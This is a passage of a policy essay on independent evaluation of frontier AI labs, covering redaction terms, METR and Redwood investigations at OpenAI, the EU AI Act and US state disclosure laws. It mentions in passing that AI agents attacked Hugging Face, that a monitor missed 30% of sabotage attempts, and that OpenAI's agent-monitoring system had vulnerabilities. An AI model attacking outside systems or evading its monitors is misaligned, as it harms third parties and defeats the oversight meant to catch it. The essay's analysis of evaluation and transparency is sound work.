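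A veto also makes accurate favorable reports less believable. Suppose evaluators assess 100 systems and find a serious flaw in 20 of them, and companies remove half of those findings from the reports. The public then sees 90 clean reports, ten of which omit a serious flaw. A company whose safeguards passed can't show that its report isn't one of the ten.

Under a rule of narrow redaction with a right to object, the company can remove only the description of the feature. The evaluator publishes the score, marks where text was removed, and says that the missing passage explains why the monitor failed. She can also object that a vaguer description would have been safe to print. Her readers learn that the monitor missed 30% of attempts and that she considers the hidden cause important, but they can't judge the cause for themselves. Another laboratory can't check whether its own models have the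 same problem. Readers may also miss the warning about the next model if it would reveal too much about the feature.

If a neutral third party decides, it reads the full draft and hears both sides. It might let the evaluator write that the misses share a cause in the model's design, and that this cause will be more common in the next model, but require the evaluator to keep the technical description secret. Readers would then know that the problem is likely to grow, and that someone with no stake in the company thought the technical details should stay secret. This rule gives readers the most information, but another organisation has to hold the secret, and the process is slow. If the decision takes three months, the next model may already be in use.

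The argument might never arise under Anthropic's current terms with METR, which put model architecture off limits. METR could find the 12 misses without learning what caused them. It could still publish the score and state that it had no access to the design.

### The edits to the Hugging Face report

In July and August 2026, two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had come to attack Hugging Face. Their terms fell between a company veto and narrow redaction. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI agreed in advance to let them describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information.

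The investigators state at the start of the report that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. Some of the redactions are easy to see. The private version for OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version "for IP reasons", so the investigators paraphrased others in curly brackets. They also note where OpenAI removed part of an agent's name and some figures.

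The brackets are a good solution because they let readers distinguish an agent's own words from a summary. OpenAI's reason for the limit is harder to assess. Seventy more short passages would hardly help a rival train a model, since the copying campaigns that Anthropic has described were thousands of times larger. Particular passages may have revealed something about OpenAI's methods, but readers can't check that.

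OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They told readers about this but didn't mark each change. Such edits can matter even when they remove no facts, because if an evaluator moves a criticism from the first page to an appendix, fewer people will read it.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls as they drafted, edited and redacted it. They stand by their substantive claims. A right to contest the company's redactions wouldn't have helped, because it doesn't cover what evaluators choose to leave out themselves.

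METR had described the same pressure in an earlier project. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that METR's need for good relationships with companies influenced the design of the exercise, which let participants leave silently. METR also set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and sometimes refrained from making an unflattering claim. An evaluator that admits this deserves more trust than one that claims to feel no pressure, but readers still don't know what METR left out.

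The investigators had some influence over OpenAI. They had planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data, and gave them a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If they had been unable to publish the limits of their evidence, OpenAI would have had less reason to fill the gaps.

OpenAI kept tighter control over another project that summer. METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's system for monitoring agents between 21 July and 11 August and found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had done so.

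Security flaws are a good reason to withhold details that could help someone exploit them, but not to hide the fact that something was redacted. This restriction is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement to Reuters that evaluators can disclose major redactions. OpenAI may have changed its practice since the exercise, and METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

One commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI, not the investigators, for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted companies to give a neutral investigator editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has after a plane crash. The NTSB writes its own reports, and US law allows it to disclose trade secrets to protect public safety, normally after the owner has had a chance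 to comment. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has proposed that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst AI incidents. Companies would still have to agree to give those researchers access.

### Leaks to rivals, and dependence on the company

Companies worry that evaluators will carry what they learn to competitors. The concern is understandable, since METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Reuters reports that the negotiators discussed having laboratory employees observe the embedded teams and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

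According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), its staff refer to unreleased models by codenames, even when everyone present knows which model they mean. For each evaluation they make a secret copy of their code that only the people on that project can open. These precautions matter because outsiders do attack METR, which disclosed in August that someone had stolen one of its keys for using public models and that attackers had later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

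Companies already accept a similar risk from their own staff, who can take years of knowledge to a competitor. Six evaluators bound by confidentiality agreements probably add little to it. Unlike a departing engineer, though, an evaluator may visit several competitors as a normal part of the job, so it seems fair to ask evaluators not to be embedded at two companies at once. This restriction would make evaluators harder to find, because few people can do this work well.

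Most ways of preventing leaks don't require control over an evaluator's conclusions. During the monitoring exercise, the two researchers used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. Keeping the devices there helps prevent private leaks, and a right to remove trade secrets helps prevent leaks in print. Knowing only that a monitor missed 30% of sabotage attempts gives a competitor very little to copy, so the fear of leaks can't justify a veto over publishing that result.

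Having employees observe the evaluators is more awkward. An engineer may not admit that her team skipped a safety check if a colleague is listening, which is presumably why METR asked for private interviews. A company could instead record who met whom and when, and have the evaluator submit any notes to a security review limited to trade secrets.

Evaluators depend on the companies they assess. METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, but it accepts free access and tokens, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. It used about $400,000 of API credits in the Hugging Face investigation. It raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could probably manage without free credits, but it still couldn't study an unreleased model without the developer's permission.

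Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone tells them so. A company that dislikes a report can choose a different evaluator next time rather than censor it.

This dependence seems a harder problem than leaks. Contracts, locked-down devices and narrow redactions can reduce leaks, and a company can sue an evaluator who breaks her promise. But if a company quietly declines to renew an evaluator's access, she can rarely prove that an unwelcome finding was the reason.

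In September, evaluators published an open letter setting out their minimum conditions: independent control of findings, broad access to laboratories and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Anthropic's terms with METR go a long way towards meeting the first two conditions. To protect evaluators from retaliation, a company could guarantee access for a fixed period, such as two years, and agree to end it early only if an outside arbitrator confirmed a breach of confidence. An evaluator who published an unwelcome finding would then keep her access for the rest of the period, though she would have to worry about retaliation again as the end approached. She would be more secure if someone other than the company chose the evaluators.

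## What does the law require providers to reveal?

Evaluators who negotiate with a company can publish only what it agrees to, but a law can require the company to disclose what it would otherwise withhold. By December 2026 the European Union and three American states had passed such laws for the most advanced models, although most duties in New York and Illinois start in 2027 or 2028. One test of these laws is whether they would help the doctoral student whose provider secretly sent 140 of her 2,000 exam questions to a weaker model.

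### The European Union's AI Act

Under Article 53 of the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task, must write technical documentation of the model, "including its training and testing process and the results of its evaluation", and keep it up to date. The provider must give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request. It must also give a shorter set of documents to companies that build products on the model, and publish a summary of the training data. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can request documents, evaluate a model, order corrections and impose fines.

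The Act lets a provider withhold trade secrets from business customers, because its duty to those customers is subject to "intellectual property rights and confidential business information or trade secrets". The Act has no such exception for the regulator, which receives the full documentation but must keep it confidential.

Since August, European law has also required chatbot providers to tell users like the student that a machine is answering them, but not which model it is.

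### What counts as "appropriate" access?

The Act covers outside testing only briefly, so the details are in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories promise to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is as safe as one already assessed or the company can't find qualified evaluators.

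The Code calls for "appropriate" access, information and time for these evaluators. Charnock and colleagues point out that this may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", and that the Code doesn't specify which methods each covers. They offer their levels AL1 to AL3 as one interpretation. Without an agreed interpretation, best practice is a weak standard because it depends on what companies already do. If no company lets outsiders examine a model's activations, a company that refuses to is still following best practice.

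The Code is more specific about what happens after release. Signatories should give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model, its reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who test in good faith and follow the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. This comes close to the safe harbour that researchers have asked for, but each company writes its own criteria for choosing evaluators. It also isn't clear whether an evaluator embedded under a private contract would benefit.

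Signatories must also update a model's documentation when relevant facts change and keep old versions for ten years. The Code only encourages them to consider publishing this documentation. For the riskiest models, they must also update a separate safety report if a change seriously weakens the case that the model is safe. Tightening a biology filter would be unlikely to require such an update, since a stricter filter makes the model safer, but the change could ruin a study already under way.

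More generally, Abraham and Bucknall point out that most current duties apply to the model itself, while providers often change the filters, system prompts and routers around it. The Commission has suggested a threshold for when a modified model should be treated as new, but it is based on training compute and mainly concerns fine-tuning. A new system prompt would not reach it, because it uses no training compute.

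### Has the Commission enforced the access rules?

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, whereas Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. In one set, the Office asked about security, independent external evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but according to Mondaq, a provider can be fined for a misleading answer.

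OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the AI Office's information requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The two companies had volunteered documents about the summer's hacking incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents. In late November, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, still described the Commission as questioning the two companies.

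The Commission has therefore used its powers to ask about external evaluation, but it doesn't appear to have ruled publicly on what counts as appropriate access. If the answers don't satisfy it, Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The first such evaluation would probably do more to define appropriate access than another round of letters, because the Commission would have to decide what its own experts need.

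### How researchers get data from online platforms

Researchers who study social media have a stronger position under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The article covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies for access to data through a national regulator (the Digital Services Coordinator). She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, show that she can protect the data and promise to publish her results free of charge. Her project must concern a systemic risk within the EU, such as harm to elections or to children, or the measures that platforms take against it.

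If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for a change, either because it doesn't have the data or because access may create "significant vulnerabilities in the security of their service or the protection of confidential information", especially trade secrets. It has to propose another way of providing the data, or other data that are "appropriate and sufficient for the purpose of the request", rather than simply refuse. The regulator has 15 days to decide.

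Much of this procedure could transfer to AI models. Suppose a virologist asks a provider for 50,000 past decisions by its biology filter, and the provider objects that these would help attackers find gaps. Under a version of Article 40, the provider would have to offer an alternative. It might let her analyse the decisions in a secure room, or run her own labelled questions through the filter and report the error rates. A regulator would decide whether the offer was good enough.

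The procedure would work less well for access to a model's internals. Platform researchers mostly ask for records that already exist, but a researcher who wants to study activations needs computing power and help from engineers. A researcher who receives an unfiltered model could also misuse it. The process is also too slow for tests before release. An objection and a decision can add 30 days to the vetting time, and outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

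The doctoral student could ask for the provider's records of how it handled her 2,000 requests. The records already exist, contain no other customer's data and reveal little about how a filter works. But she would have to persuade a regulator that her exam scores bear on a systemic risk, and she has no particular reason to suspect that anything is wrong.

Article 40 may already cover some AI systems within large platforms. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act over its Grok tool, Help Net Security reports. A researcher might be able to use Article 40 to request X's data on Grok, but not a copy of the model.

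### How far do trade-secret laws reach?

In both European and American law, information is generally a trade secret if it isn't widely known, it is valuable because it is secret, and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. A model's architecture clearly qualifies. A provider could argue that its routing policy does too, since a rival might learn from it how to cut costs. Researchers' need for the information isn't part of the definition, so legislators have to decide separately when that need justifies requiring disclosure.

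Trade secret laws punish people who obtain or reveal secrets improperly. Working out a secret by testing a product is normally lawful, so a researcher who could tell from the answers that a provider had switched models wouldn't have stolen a trade secret, though she might have broken the provider's terms of service.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act, an American law of 2016, also protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. An embedded evaluator who found evidence that a company had broken California's rules could take it to the state's Attorney General, but this protection wouldn't cover her if she published it.

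### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026 to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. It adds duties for large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million. Before releasing a new or substantially modified model, every covered developer must publish a report that includes "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses of the frontier model". Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law doesn't require them to involve any.

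The covert limit on AI research in Claude Fable 5 was arguably a restriction of this kind. But SB 53 allows a developer to put the required information in its system card, so the passage on page 13 of Anthropic's card would probably have met the requirement. The clause doesn't require the developer to tell users when a restriction applies to them. A developer that adds another filter after release may not have to publish a new report, because only a substantial modification to the model requires one. Each large developer's safety framework explains how it decides what is substantial.

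SB 53 permits redactions needed to protect the developer's trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must then "describe the character and justification of the redaction", as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. For example, a company could remove a classifier's threshold and explain that attackers would find it useful, but it couldn't delete the paragraph without comment.

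This rule is better for readers than the terms of last summer's monitoring exercise at OpenAI, which didn't let METR and Redwood independently disclose redactions. But it applies only to documents that the developer publishes to comply with SB 53, not to an evaluator's own report. The law also sends some of the most useful information only to the state. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and the public can't obtain those reports under California's public records law.

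New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The Senate's amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's redaction rule almost word for word. It also gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and requires large developers to describe their safety practices "in detail".

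Maximum penalties vary widely. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists a maximum of $1 million in California. In New York and Illinois, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with annual revenue of $65 billion, as Anthropic's revenue rate suggested last summer, takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The EU's maximum of 3% of annual turnover would be nearly $2 billion for the same company.

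### Audits in Illinois, and auditors in California

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies much of California's law and adds an annual audit. From January 2028, every large developer must hire an independent third party to check whether it complies. Latham & Watkins describe this as the first such requirement in the United States. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result, but the developer chooses the auditor.

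The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. To protect its secrets, the developer can make her read documents on its premises, forbid her to copy them or take notes, and bind her to confidentiality. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of her report within 30 days of receiving it. The state also receives a redacted copy, so the auditor may be the only outsider who knows the report's full contents. However, the act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that officials may sometimes get one.

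The audit checks whether a company follows the act and its own safety framework, so a company with weak tests could pass by running them as promised. SB 315, like SB 53, bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor might discover that a risk assessment described a different model from the one on sale. The auditor would have little reason, though, to look into 140 exam questions.

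In September 2026 California passed two laws on auditors. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in AI risks. These organisations would report every year on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding, and would have to justify redactions as developers do. Under Section 8898.4, no developer has to hire one.

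The other law, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires anyone who sells audits of compliance with the state's AI rules to join a public register by 2029. Auditors can't seek or negotiate a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would have barred them from working for the company for 12 months afterwards. The two laws may make audits more trustworthy, but they don't give auditors access to anything new.

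### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. In June 2026 President Trump set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. On 29 September he signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

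Nobody can enforce the accord in court, but it may still have some effect because OpenAI linked its November agreements with evaluators to it. An auditor who works for a company under a voluntary agreement can still publish only what that agreement allows, so the accord does not settle the disputes over redaction and editorial control. It is also unlikely to replace the audits in Illinois. The state will accept compliance with an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document, but a set of promises probably doesn't qualify.

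### Who receives the information?

| Rules | Main recipients | Protection for secrets | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Regulators, business customers, and the public for training data | Regulators keep them confidential, and customers don't receive them | In force |
| Code of Practice | AI Office and selected evaluators | Companies can leave them out of public summaries | Voluntary |
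| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Vetted researchers | Platforms can propose another form of access | In force for large platforms and search engines |
| SB 53 | Public and state | Redactions, with reasons | In force |
| RAISE Act | Public and state | Redactions, with reasons | Starts January 2027 |
| SB 315 | Public, state and auditor | Redactions, and security rules for the auditor | Starts January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
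| SB 813 and AB 1405 | State agency, which receives information about auditors | Redactions, with reasons, under SB 813 | Passed, with deadlines in 2028 and 2029 |
| White House accord | External auditor | No legal rule | Voluntary |

Only Article 40 gives independent researchers a legal way to get information that a company hasn't published, and it doesn't cover AI models as such. None of these rules requires a provider to tell an ordinary researcher how it handled her request.

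General laws against deceptive business practices might help the student, since she paid for one model and received answers from another. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission could take up such a case, but she couldn't sue under the commission's own statute. She would also have to discover the substitution before she could complain.

### Should the law require a notice for each request?

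A legislature could require a provider to label every answer that came from a substitute model or that a safeguard blocked or weakened. The provider already has this information, because its own software switches the model or applies the safeguard. Anthropic's API returns much of it, so providing it can't be prohibitively expensive. Annual audits and release-day reports can't replace these labels, because a researcher needs to know which individual answers to set aside.

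A legal duty would also remove a commercial incentive to hide substitutions. A provider that labels its substitutions lets testers publish separate scores, as they did for Fable 5, and one of those scores may be embarrassing. A competitor that hides its substitutions gets a single, better-looking score. Labeling would put a company at less of a disadvantage if all its rivals had to do it too.

One objection is that a notice would help attackers test a filter. Legislators could address this by letting providers leave out how the filter works and delay a notice if they show an outside reviewer that giving it immediately would be dangerous.

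Defining what a provider has to report would be harder. Providers constantly move requests between machines and adjust their software, which can change an answer slightly. If they had to report every adjustment, researchers would ignore the notices. But a law that covered only a change of model would let a provider legally weaken the requested model with a steering vector and not report it. Providers would have to report deliberate interventions that materially change an answer, and lawyers would disagree about which changes are material.

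Enforcement would also be difficult, since outsiders can rarely detect a missing label. A law might therefore burden only honest companies. Auditors with access to a provider's logs could reduce this problem. If a provider failed to label 1% of the answers it had altered, an auditor who checked 300 altered answers at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing label. In the United States, companies might also challenge the duty in court as compelled speech.

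Public pressure ended Anthropic's covert limit without any legal order, as opponents can point out, but that pressure was possible only because Anthropic had disclosed the limit.
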